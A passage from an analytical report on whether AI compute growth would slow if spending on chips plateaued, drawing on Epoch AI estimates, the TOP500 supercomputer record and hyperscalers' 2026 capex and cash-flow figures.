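| 1.15x (partial slowdown) | 1.33x |
| 1.0x (density stops improving) | 1.16x |

Design research also costs money, so the last row is not a strict lower limit. Falling margins would make the problem worse because Nvidia would have less profit to spend on the next generation, even though developers would get cheaper chips.

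The critic who raised the objection accepted that makers of mobile phones and other products might buy enough advanced chips to keep density research growing. Some historical evidence supports this. GPU price-performance improved by about 1.33x a year from 2006 to 2021, before the present boom in AI spending. During that period, AI developers benefited from research that other customers had largely paid for. They can rely less on other customers' funding if they become the main buyers of the most advanced chips.

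Recent data also suggest that spending and progress are only weakly linked over short periods. Spending on the chips in Epoch AI's series rose about sixteenfold between early 2023 and late 2025, while price-performance improved at most slightly faster than before. This does not refute the objection, because, as Nesov pointed out, research takes a long time to reach products.

If spending plateaued, research budgets would stay high. If the same budget produces a smaller improvement each year, price-performance growth would slow gradually. A fall in spending would be more serious, because chip companies might cancel projects that later generations of chips depend on.

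## Measurements of compute growth up to late 2026

How far compute growth would fall after a spending plateau depends on its current rate, which differs between a single training run, a single developer and the world as a whole. The supercomputer rates in the table come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), and the rest are Epoch AI estimates.

| Series | What it counts | Period | Growth factor | Doubling time |
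|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP in the largest language-model runs | since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months |
| Training cost | dollars spent on a frontier run | current trend | 3.5 | 6.6 months |
| New capacity | computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter | 2023 | about 6 | 4.6 months |
| New capacity | same | since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Installed compute | all AI chips in the world | 2025 | about 3 | 7.6 months |
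| Largest data center, by computing power | H100-equivalents at one site | since August 2024 | 3.3 | 7 months |
| Largest data center, by electric power | megawatts for computing hardware at one site | since mid-2024 | 2.3 | 10 months |
| OpenAI's power capacity | gigawatts in the data centers it uses | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 3.1 | 7.4 months |
| OpenAI's computing power | H100-equivalents in those data centers | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 4.1 | 5.9 months |
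| Leading AI supercomputers, speed | peak 16-bit FLOP per second | 2019 to early 2025 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Leading AI supercomputers, cost | purchase cost of hardware in 2025 dollars | 2019 to early 2025 | 1.9 | 13 months |

Several of the supercomputer study's authors work at Epoch AI, so nearly all of these estimates come from one organization.

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its power capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold rise in two years. Computing power grew faster than power capacity because newer chips perform more operations per watt. The conversion requires assumptions about which chips OpenAI used, and the 90% interval for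 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

OpenAI's R&D compute probably grew more slowly than its total compute in 2025. R&D used about half of the company's compute that year and a larger share in 2024. Total compute grew 4.5x in 2025, so if R&D's 2024 share was two thirds, for example, R&D compute grew about 3.4x.

Spending by individual developers has grown at similar rates. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute spending has grown 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include the cost of serving users.

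Several companies have held the record for the largest data center. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus 1 had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and Meta's Prometheus had about 760,000 in May 2026. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, with 1.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that electric power grows more slowly, doubling every ten months. Dividing the growth in computing power by the growth in electric power suggests that the largest sites gained about 1.4x a year in computing power per watt.

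The site with the most electric power does not always have the most computing power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first at about 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 second at about 946. About 80% of these power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Operators can also divide a site among many users, so its size gives only an upper limit on the size of a single-site training run.

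### Where the growth in training compute comes from

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* covers 42 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest at its release. The computing power used to train them grew about 2.4x a year, close to the 2.3x growth in the world's stock of Nvidia chips. Longer training runs accounted for most of the remaining growth in total training compute.

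Pilz and colleagues reach a similar result with data on the machines themselves. The computing speed of the fastest company-owned systems grew 3.0x a year, measured in whichever number format gave the highest speed, and the length of the largest training runs grew 1.4x a year. Multiplying the two gives 4.2x a year, which matches an earlier estimate of training compute growth from 2018 to 2024.

Throughout the period, the largest company systems were about ten times as fast as the largest runs required. Some of the extra capacity may have gone to experiments or other work, but the gap suggests that system size did not directly limit the largest runs.

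The cost of a training run can also rise faster than the cost of the hardware it uses. Running the same chips for twice as long roughly doubles spending on the run without adding to hardware costs. Pilz and colleagues give this as one reason why their 1.9x growth in hardware cost is below an earlier estimate of 2.4x for total training costs. Another is that the earlier estimate includes research staff. The 3.5x on Epoch AI's dashboard is higher than both, so a forecaster has to state which kind of spending levels off.

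### Whether spending and chip prices explain the growth in new capacity

New capacity should grow at the rate of chip spending multiplied by the rate of price-performance. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts capex growth at 70% a year since early 2023. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) counted separately and found growth of 72% over the year to mid-2025. Combining the Epoch AI rate with the 1.49x growth in price-performance gives:

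1.70 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5x a year

This equals the observed growth in new capacity since 2024. Companies report capex without adjusting for inflation, so the unadjusted price-performance rate of 1.45x is a better match, but the product still rounds to 2.5x.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the price-performance rate and the capacity series both use Epoch AI's chip sales data, so only the capex figure is independent. Capex also pays for buildings, power equipment and computing unrelated to AI. Epoch AI's estimates of spending on AI chips exclude those costs. Adding up the quarterly estimates gives the following annual figures, in which the last column is the product of the two before it.

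| Year | Chip spending (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in price-performance | Implied growth in new capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1x | 1.23x | 3.8x |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.63x | 1.91x | 3.1x |

Chip spending grew 63% in 2025, slightly less than the capex trend. Combined with the price-performance trend, this implies faster growth in capacity than the 2.7x that Epoch AI gives for newly installed compute that year. One likely reason is that the price-performance series adjusts for numerical precision, while the capacity series does not.

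Higher spending accounted for about 85% of the growth in new capacity in 2024, measured on a log scale, but only about 43% in 2025, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If buyers had spent the same amount as the year before, new capacity would have grown 1.2x in 2024 and 1.9x in 2025. The slowdown in the first years after spending plateaus could therefore look mild or severe depending on when new chips arrive, even if the long-run growth rate is close to 1.5x.

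### Leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025

Pilz and colleagues provide a second check over a longer period. They collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers, meaning groups of AI chips on one campus that can train large models, and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

The speed of these systems grew 2.5x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4x to 2.7x. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew roughly 1.6x a year, and each accounted for about half of the growth. Hardware cost grew 1.9x a year after inflation, with an interval of 1.8x to 2.1x. Power requirements doubled each year.

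Dividing growth in speed by growth in cost gives:

2.5 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 1.3x a year

This is how fast the leading systems would have grown on a flat hardware budget. It is probably lower than 1.49x because the data end before Blackwell chips made up a large part of the market and because the costs include servers and networking equipment. The result supports using the older range of 1.3x to 1.4x for complete systems.

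New capacity from worldwide chip sales has also grown 2.5x a year since 2024, but the match with the growth rate of the largest machines is partly a coincidence. The sales figure covers a later period, and its growth came more from price-performance and less from spending than that of the largest machines.

The sample is also incomplete. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. It covers government systems better than company systems, which grew faster (2.7x a year, compared with 1.9x for government and academic systems). The researchers expect 90% of their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost.

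The starting date also has a large effect. Summit, a US government supercomputer, led the ranking in January 2019 and was well above the later trend. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, was a little over 50 times as fast. Comparing only these two machines gives growth of about 1.9x a year, much less than the fitted 2.5x.

### How far growth would fall

If worldwide spending on AI chips stopped rising while price-performance kept improving at 1.49x a year, growth in new capacity would fall from 2.5x to about 1.5x a year. New capacity would then double every 21 months instead of every nine, or 2.3 times as long. The compute used in single training runs has grown 4x or 5x a year, so if its growth slowed to the same rate, its doubling time would become 3.5 to 4 times as long.

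Compute for single training runs is growing faster than 2.5x a year because runs are getting longer, number formats are getting shorter, and the leading companies hold a growing share of the world's chips. Once these temporary gains end, growth would fall towards 2.5x a year if spending kept rising at its present pace, and to about 1.5x if spending stopped rising.

Budgets could prevent the first of these falls only by growing faster. To keep compute growing 4x a year from chip supply alone, companies would have to increase spending about 2.7x every year (4 ÷ 1.49). Starting from AI capex of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

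Growth in installed compute would slow more gradually. If new capacity has grown 2.5x a year for several years, the latest year's chips provide about 60% of installed compute. If spending then stayed flat and no chips were retired, installed compute would grow about 1.9x in the first year, 1.7x in the second and 1.6x in the third, with annual growth then approaching 1.5x.

### Whether growth in new capacity has already slowed

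New capacity grew much more slowly after 2023, but 2023 was an unusual year. Nvidia's H100 had just become widely available, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush to buy it. Quarterly spending on AI chips roughly quadrupled during the year.

Evidence of a further slowdown since 2024 is weak. Epoch AI sees some signs of one but does not find them statistically significant. They may also reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July 2026 quarter. A few days after Epoch AI published that assessment, Somala and You estimated in its *Data Insights* that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips had doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. One supplier's quarter cannot establish a trend, but an increase of that size could easily change an estimate based on so few quarters.

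A change in the headline growth figure can also look like a slowdown. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarizes an Epoch AI estimate from January 2026 of 3.3x growth a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. The newer estimate of 2.5x is lower at least partly because it starts in 2024 and leaves out the surge of 2023.

Plans for the largest data centers suggest that growth will slow. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Growth from Colossus 2's 1.5 million in November 2026 would be about 2.2x a year, compared with 3.3x a year since 2024. However, Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has begun, so it could still add a larger project.

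### The gap in training-compute data since early 2025

The 5x growth rate for training compute is the least certain of these figures for the most recent period. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data after early 2025 on closed frontier models, whose developers do not release the trained parameters. The dashboard is dated November 2026, but the rise it describes, about 10,000-fold since 2020, would take only 5.7 years at 5x a year.

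Estimates of training compute have become more indirect. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, Epoch AI lists 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and labels the figure "Speculative". The estimate is based on the probable compute of an earlier, smaller Anthropic model, an assumption that the company scaled up from there, and a comparison of the result with other developers' models. Because it relies on an assumption of typical scaling, it provides little independent evidence of how fast developers are scaling.

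Training compute has not risen steadily across the few better-documented models. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in spring 2026. OpenAI is thought to have used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

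Developers may have held back from larger training runs for reasons other than cost. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies were putting large amounts of compute into experiments to find better training methods before committing to expensive runs. It also notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. If larger runs brought too little benefit, growth in the compute used for final runs could have slowed while budgets were still rising, and a forecaster might mistake this for the start of a spending plateau.

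There appear to be no public estimates of comparable quality for the closed frontier models of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The available figures are informal. One commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* uses a figure of about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for the main training phase and guesses each model's size from the memory of the chips that probably run it. Nesov's 2026 series gives a similar figure of 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

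If growth had continued at 5x a year from Grok 4, the largest model released in November 2026 would have needed about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The informal figures are well below that, but they cover only the main training phase, and later training may be substantial. Nesov derives his figures from the hardware he believes developers had available, so they cannot show whether developers used that hardware for larger runs.

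The long-run average is also a poor guide to recent changes. Suppose training compute grew 5x a year for five years and then 2.5x a year for 18 months. The average over the whole period would still be about 4.3x a year, within Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The annual growth factor for the largest runs could therefore have halved since early 2025 without contradicting the published trend.

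## The historical record of the largest supercomputers

The data on AI computing cover only a few years, all of them before any spending plateau. Scientific supercomputers have a much longer record. Their performance grew rapidly for two decades, then more slowly from around 2013. Like AI data centers, they became faster both because their owners built bigger machines and because hardware improved. They are therefore the closest past case of the slowdown that Nesov and others expect.

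The record comes from the TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest known supercomputers that researchers in Germany and the United States have published twice a year since June 1993. They rank machines by measured speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, a longer format than AI developers use for training. Owners decide whether to submit a result. Speeds below are in gigaflops (10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per second), teraflops (10<sup>12</sup>), petaflops (10<sup>15</sup>) and exaflops (10<sup>18</sup>).

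### Growth before and after 2013

The CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory was the first machine to lead the TOP500 list, at 59.7 gigaflops, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. Twenty years later, TOP500's *June 2013* (2013) ranked China's Tianhe-2 first at 33.86 petaflops. Tianhe-2 was about 567,000 times as fast as the CM-5, which works out to growth of 1.94x a year.

El Capitan, a US government machine, took first place in November 2024 at 1.742 exaflops, about 51 times the speed of Tianhe-2. That is growth of 1.41x a year since June 2013. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) reports a later measurement of El Capitan at 1.809 exaflops. A Chinese machine, LineShine, overtook it in June 2026 at 2.198 exaflops. LineShine still led in November 2026, so growth from June 2013 to that date was lower, at 1.36x a year.

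| List | Leading machine | Country | Linpack speed | Annual growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | CM-5 | US | 59.7 gigaflops | – |
| November 1997 | ASCI Red | US | 1.34 teraflops | 2.0x |
| November 2002 | Earth Simulator | Japan | 35.9 teraflops | 1.9x |
| November 2008 | Roadrunner | US | 1.11 petaflops | 1.8x |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2 | China | 33.9 petaflops | 2.1x |
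| June 2018 | Summit | US | 122 petaflops | 1.3x |
| November 2024 | El Capitan | US | 1.74 exaflops | 1.5x |
| November 2026 | LineShine | China | 2.20 exaflops | 1.1x |

Using Tianhe-2 as the dividing point raises the growth rate before 2013 and lowers the rate after it, because the machine appeared two years earlier than expected. A fitted trend depends less on single machines. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) reports growth of 1.89x a year, based on a trend fitted to the fastest machine on each November list from 1993 to 2014. The same kind of fit from 2013 to 2026 gives about 1.45x. Depending on the method, the leading machine's speed doubled about every 13 months before the slowdown and every 22 to 27 months after it.

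Shorter periods can be misleading. No machine beat Tianhe-2 for three years, but in the four years to mid-2022 the top speed grew about 1.7x a year, and an observer could easily have concluded that the slowdown was over.

The trend probably does not depend on the choice of test. Strohmaier and colleagues compared the leading machines' Linpack results with the speeds of programs that won the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific programs that run on large machines. The winners' speeds grew 1.85x a year, almost as fast as the Linpack results. Linpack does make the machines look fast, because it makes little demand on memory. On a second test that depends much more on memory, LineShine reaches 22 petaflops, 1% of its Linpack speed.

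Growth slowed mainly because new leaders appeared less often. First place changed hands 16 times in the 20 years to June 2013, or once every 15 months, but only six times in the 13 years since. The speedup from one leader to the next shrank much less. *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers* (Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai, 2020) found that new leaders up to 2018 were on average twice as fast as the machines they replaced. The average increase per change since 2013 is also about twofold.

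Sim and colleagues also compared the leading supercomputers with Moore's law, which they took as a doubling every 18 months from the CM-5's speed. Tianhe-2 was about 55 times as fast as this rate would predict for 2013, but LineShine is only about seven times as fast as it would predict for 2026.

### Why growth slowed

Growth slowed first at the bottom of the TOP500 list. Strohmaier and colleagues, who compile the list, found that the speed of the machine in 500th place grew 1.91x a year until 2008 and 1.55x a year afterwards. The average speed of all 500 machines kept growing at its old rate until about 2013.

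To find the cause, they examined the new machines on each list, except those with unusual processors or accelerators (chips such as GPUs that work alongside ordinary processors). They looked separately at the number of processors in each machine and the speed of each processor.

| Annual growth | Until 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors per machine | 1.29x | 1.07x |
| Speed per processor | 1.45x | 1.45x |
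| Product of the two | 1.87x | 1.55x |
| Speed of the machine in 500th place | 1.91x | 1.55x |

Processors kept improving at the same rate, because manufacturers put more cores (units that calculate independently) on each one when single cores stopped getting faster. But the number of processors in each machine almost stopped growing, and this slowdown explains about 90% of the fall from 1.91x to 1.55x, measured on a logarithmic scale.

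Strohmaier later put more weight on the hardware. In a talk reported by The Next Platform (2019), he blamed the end of Dennard scaling, the tendency of transistors to use less power as they shrink. Until about 2005 to 2007, this let manufacturers raise clock speeds without overheating their chips. Since then they have mostly added cores, which programs can rarely use as efficiently as a faster clock.

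In his account, companies, which own many of the machines near the bottom of the list, soon postponed purchases or bought smaller machines because new hardware offered less improvement for the money. Government laboratories, which have fairly stable annual budgets, saved for an extra year or two and bought larger machines, which kept the top of the list growing until about 2013. After that, they could not keep lengthening the time between purchases, partly because old machines also fall behind in memory and storage.

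This is consistent with steady progress in speed per processor if the processors, or the electricity to run them, became more expensive. Neither source gives the prices needed to check. The slowdown lasted long after the recession that began in 2007, which some observers at the time blamed for it.

Reports from the period support the later date for the largest machines. The Register (2014) reported that in June 2014 the list's compilers called overall growth a historical low and said that very large installations up to June 2013 had hidden the weakness lower on the list. By November 2015, six of the top ten machines dated from 2011 or 2012, which TOP500's *Highlights* (2015) described as an unprecedented age.

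Owners throughout the list were also keeping their machines longer. Feldman (2017) found in *TOP500 Meanderings* that the average time a machine spent on the list had tripled since 2008. Published figures for the average age of machines disagree, but all show an increase. Until 2012, about 190 of the 500 machines on each list were new.

### How much of the slowdown came from budgets

The number of processors is a poor measure of spending, because a laboratory can buy more of them with the same money when they get cheaper. The TOP500 does not record what machines cost, and the few public prices are hard to compare. Jaguar, the leader in November 2009, cost about $104 million and Tianhe-2 about $390 million, which suggests that spending on the leading machine rose by about 1.4x a year between them. Lobner reports that in April 2015 the US Department of Energy announced $200 million for a machine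 called Aurora, about half the price of Tianhe-2. Three prices from two countries are not enough to show when budgets stopped rising.

Electric power is better documented, and it generally rises with the size of a machine. The machine with the highest power use on the list needed about 2 megawatts in 2007, by Feldman's figures, and Tianhe-2 needed 17.8 megawatts in 2013, an increase of about 1.4x a year. LineShine, which now uses the most power, needs 42.2 megawatts, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Power use therefore grew only about 1.07x a year from 2013 to 2026.

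These figures allow a rough division of the slowdown at the top of the list:

- From late 2007 to mid-2013 the speed of the leading machine grew about 2.1x a year, and from then until June 2026 it grew 1.38x.
- Slower growth in power use accounts for roughly 70% of that fall on a logarithmic scale.
- Slower growth in energy efficiency (operations per unit of energy) accounts for the rest. Between Tianhe-2 and LineShine it grew about 1.29x a year.

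The division is approximate because the fastest machine in 2007 was not the one that used the most power. It also measures size, and money is not the only limit on size. Feldman points out that money a center spends on extra electricity can't be spent on hardware, and that once the center has used all the power its building can supply, it has to expand the building, wait for more efficient chips or rent computing elsewhere. Designers of the first exaflops machines aimed for 20 to 30 megawatts, and El Capitan uses 29.7 megawatts.

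Market forecasts also cast doubt on a sudden change in budgets. In 2012, the research firm Hyperion forecast that spending on supercomputer servers would grow 7.3% a year, and in 2017 it forecast 5.8% a year. If those forecasts were roughly right, most buyers' budgets were growing slowly before and after the slowdown. Faster growth in spending was probably limited to a few very large government machines, and it seems to have weakened after Tianhe-2.

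### Machines missing from the list

Some of the fastest machines never appeared on the TOP500, so the official leaders may understate growth. The best-known example is OceanLight, an exaflops machine that a Chinese national center completed in March 2021 but did not submit. The official leader then, Japan's Fugaku, ran at 0.44 exaflops. If OceanLight could sustain 1 exaflops on Linpack, the top speed had grown about 1.55x a year since Tianhe-2, rather than the 1.39x implied by Fugaku.

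China stopped submitting its leading machines in 2023 after years of US export controls, according to The Express Tribune (2026), though LineShine was a rare exception. The number of Chinese machines on the list fell from 228 in November 2019 to 18 in November 2026.

Private AI systems are a larger omission. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, told the newspaper that LineShine would not make the top five if hyperscalers submitted their machines. Microsoft's Eagle, one of the few private AI systems on the list, has 14,400 H100 chips and a Linpack speed of 561 petaflops, or 39 teraflops per chip. At the same speed per chip, the 100,000 H100s at xAI's Colossus 1 would have reached 3.9 exaflops in September 2024, more than twice El Capitan's speed two months later.

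With Colossus 1 as the end point, growth since Tianhe-2 rises from 1.41x to about 1.52x a year. The higher figure is probably a slight overestimate, since larger systems tend to lose more time to communication between chips. Counting the missing machines therefore makes the slowdown up to 2024 smaller but does not remove it.

After 2024 the TOP500 list is a poor guide to the largest computers, because AI data centers have since grown far larger. Their sizes are given in H100-equivalents, which compare chips on 8-bit arithmetic and cannot be converted into Linpack speeds. TOP500 (2026) counted 27 new machines on the November 2026 list, the fewest ever, and the top ten did not change. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the combined speed of all 500 machines had risen 4.4% in six months. The speed needed for 500th place has grown only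 about 1.15x a year since June 2019.

Much of the recent weakness comes from competition with AI. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes the shortage of new machines to hyperscalers buying up memory and other components. The list's compilers likewise concluded that growth had moved to AI data centers. The years since about 2022 are therefore weak evidence of what happens when spending on computing stops rising, because total spending was rising very fast.

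### How well the comparison fits AI

The supercomputer record fits the arithmetic argument in two respects. Growth fell to about 1.4x a year, close to the rate at which GPU price-performance improved over much of the same period. On the official list, growth stayed near that rate for more than a decade. The growth of AI systems could slow more sharply than that of supercomputers did, because rising spending contributes more to it.

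This agreement follows partly from the definitions, but the record also shows that nothing else made up for the slower growth in machine size. Laboratories postponed the slowdown by saving for larger machines, and many added GPUs or other accelerators, but speeds never returned to their old trend. Adding accelerators gave a one-time gain, so the rate of 1.4x may overstate what steady hardware progress alone would have delivered.

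After a plateau, hardware may improve more slowly for AI developers than it did for supercomputer owners, who could rely more on research that other customers paid for. Recent supercomputers offer some evidence of this risk. Frontier, which entered service in 2022, performs about 55 billion operations per second per watt, and JUPITER, a German machine from 2025, performs about 63 billion. That is an improvement of only 1.05x a year, compared with about 1.45x a year from Tianhe-2 to Frontier. Progress in 64-bit arithmetic probably slowed because its users were no longer chip designers' most important customers, and designers gave priority to the shorter number formats that AI uses. The slowdown is therefore evidence of where companies direct their research, and only indirect evidence of how much research they would do if total sales stopped growing.

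The comparison with supercomputers is least reliable for predicting how long a plateau would last. Governments buy supercomputers for science and weapons research, and a faster machine does not bring in revenue to pay for its successor. AI developers sell what their computers produce, so they can raise spending again if revenue rises after a pause. If revenue disappoints, lenders and investors can force cuts much faster than a government normally would. The largest computers overall started growing rapidly again in the 2020s, when private companies found a commercial reason to build them.

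Machine size, power limits and the end of easy clock-speed gains also affected growth between 2008 and 2013, and without reliable prices nobody can say how much a plateau in budgets alone would have slowed it. The supercomputer record is good evidence that a fast-growing field of computing can slow to about 1.4x a year and stay there for a decade, but it can't be used to predict when AI will slow down or how likely that is.

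## Company accounts and market signals of a spending plateau

The companies that build AI data centers depend on customers, lenders and shareholders for money, so their accounts give the most direct evidence of whether spending is about to level off. In late 2026 capital expenditure was still rising fast, but at three of the four largest hyperscalers it had exceeded the cash their businesses generated.

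### Budgets in the third quarter of 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a regular tally of their results (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Company forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | $220 billion |
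| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | 30% | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | 84% | $720–740 billion |

These totals only approximate AI spending. Amazon's budget also pays for robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, and the companies do not all treat leased equipment the same way.

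In January the four companies' plans for 2026 added up to about $640 billion. By July the total was $720–745 billion. Microsoft then cut its forecast by $5 billion and Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount, which left the October range slightly lower. Fitzgerald calculates that the third quarter equaled 84% of the four companies' capex for all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. Growth from that total to $730 billion in 2026, the middle of the October range, is 1.7x a year, the same as Epoch AI's longer trend.

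Reports disagree about which year Microsoft's $170 billion covers, but the arithmetic supports calendar 2026. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, gave the figure for that year. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026), at one point assigns it to Microsoft's 2027 fiscal year, which runs from July 2026 to June 2027. Microsoft spent $118.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*, and expected to spend more than $50 billion in the last three, for a total of about $170 billion. If the figure were for fiscal 2027, Microsoft would have at most $75 billion left for the first half of 2027, or about $37 billion a quarter. That would be a drop from the last quarter of 2026,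 but Hood said that spending would accelerate in those months.

### What the forecasts for 2027 imply

None of the four companies had given a 2027 budget by early November. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, expects capex to "increase significantly" and promised details with the fourth-quarter results. 聯合新聞網 puts Alphabet's 2027 capex above $300 billion, or about 1.5 times the 2026 figure, but it quotes no number from Ashkenazi.

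Outside forecasts are more specific. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend $1 trillion. Bank of America expects hyperscalers to spend up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24 (2026). The bank's figure may include Oracle, a smaller cloud company that spent $55.7 billion in its fiscal year to May 2026, so the table covers both cases.

| Forecast for 2027 | Capex in 2026 | Capex in 2027 | Implied growth factor |
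|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald, four companies | $730 billion | $1,000 billion | 1.37 |
| Bank of America, if it covers the same four | $730 billion | $1,163 billion | 1.59 |
| Bank of America, if it includes Oracle | at least $786 billion | $1,163 billion | 1.48 or less |

All of these growth rates are below the 1.7x a year of 2024 to 2026. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, growth in new capacity would fall from 2.5x a year to between 2.0x and 2.3x. In a spending plateau, by contrast, the four companies' capex would be only about $750 billion in 2027 if prices rise by 3%.

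Bank of America's number is an upper estimate, and a forecast one year ahead depends heavily on what the companies have already hinted. The estimate is better evidence about construction under way than about what happens after 2027.

### How far cash and borrowing can stretch

Operating cash flow is the money a company's business brings in over a period, before it pays for buildings and equipment. Subtracting capex leaves free cash flow. While it is positive, a company can pay for its data centers out of its own income. Once it turns negative, the company has to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

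Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the 12 months to September. This implies that it spent about $211 billion on property and equipment, or 125% of operating cash flow, up from 89% a year earlier. Alphabet's capex equaled 121% of its operating cash flow in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*), although a European Commission fine and a build-up of chip stock also reduced its cash flow. Microsoft, by contrast, spent $39.4 billion in cash on property and equipment in the quarter, or 68% of its operating cash flow of about $58 billion.

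The four companies' combined 12-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, by Fitzgerald's count. If capex keeps outgrowing operating cash flow, the need for outside funding can grow quickly. Suppose a company's capex and operating cash flow are both $100 billion, and capex then grows 70% a year while operating cash flow grows 30%, about Amazon's recent rate. The company has to raise $40 billion from outside in the first year, $120 billion in the second and $272 billion in the third. If lenders and shareholders would supply no more than a fixed proportion of its operating cash flow, capex could grow only as fast as that cash flow, at 30% a year. Such a limit would slow spending growth well before stopping it.

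Large technology companies have so far been able to raise outside money. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027, according to LaC News24. In the third quarter Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares, more than four times its cash shortfall for the quarter. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion from new shares and Meta is considering $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

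Bank of America expects hyperscalers to spend about $163 billion more than they generate in 2027. That is less than the five companies borrowed in nine months of 2026, so lenders could probably cover it if they remained willing. But companies also borrow to replace old debt and to pay shareholders, so they would need to borrow more than $163 billion in total.

Investors became less willing to fund the spending in late October. On October 29 the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value, by Business Standard's count. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in their worst trading day ever. Capex was only part of the reason, since Google Search revenue had grown 12%, below the 15% analysts expected. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Microsoft, which still had positive free cash flow, ended the day down 0.2%. A lower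 share price makes raising more money more expensive. After a 13% fall, a company has to issue about 15% more shares to raise the same sum.

Oracle (2026) expects its capex to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and to fall in fiscal 2029, which begins in June 2028. It also promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional capital through fiscal 2030. In fiscal 2026, it exceeded its own capex forecast by $5.7 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*.

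Oracle is in a weaker position than the four larger companies. It had $125 billion in borrowings at the end of August and relies heavily on one loss-making customer, OpenAI, according to CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive*. It has therefore set a limit that larger companies may not reach for years. Its capex is also less than a tenth of theirs. A fall in Oracle's capex would not necessarily mean less computing, because the company expects some customers to supply their own hardware. OpenAI, for instance, could buy the chips and put them in an Oracle building.

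### Cloud revenue and unmet demand

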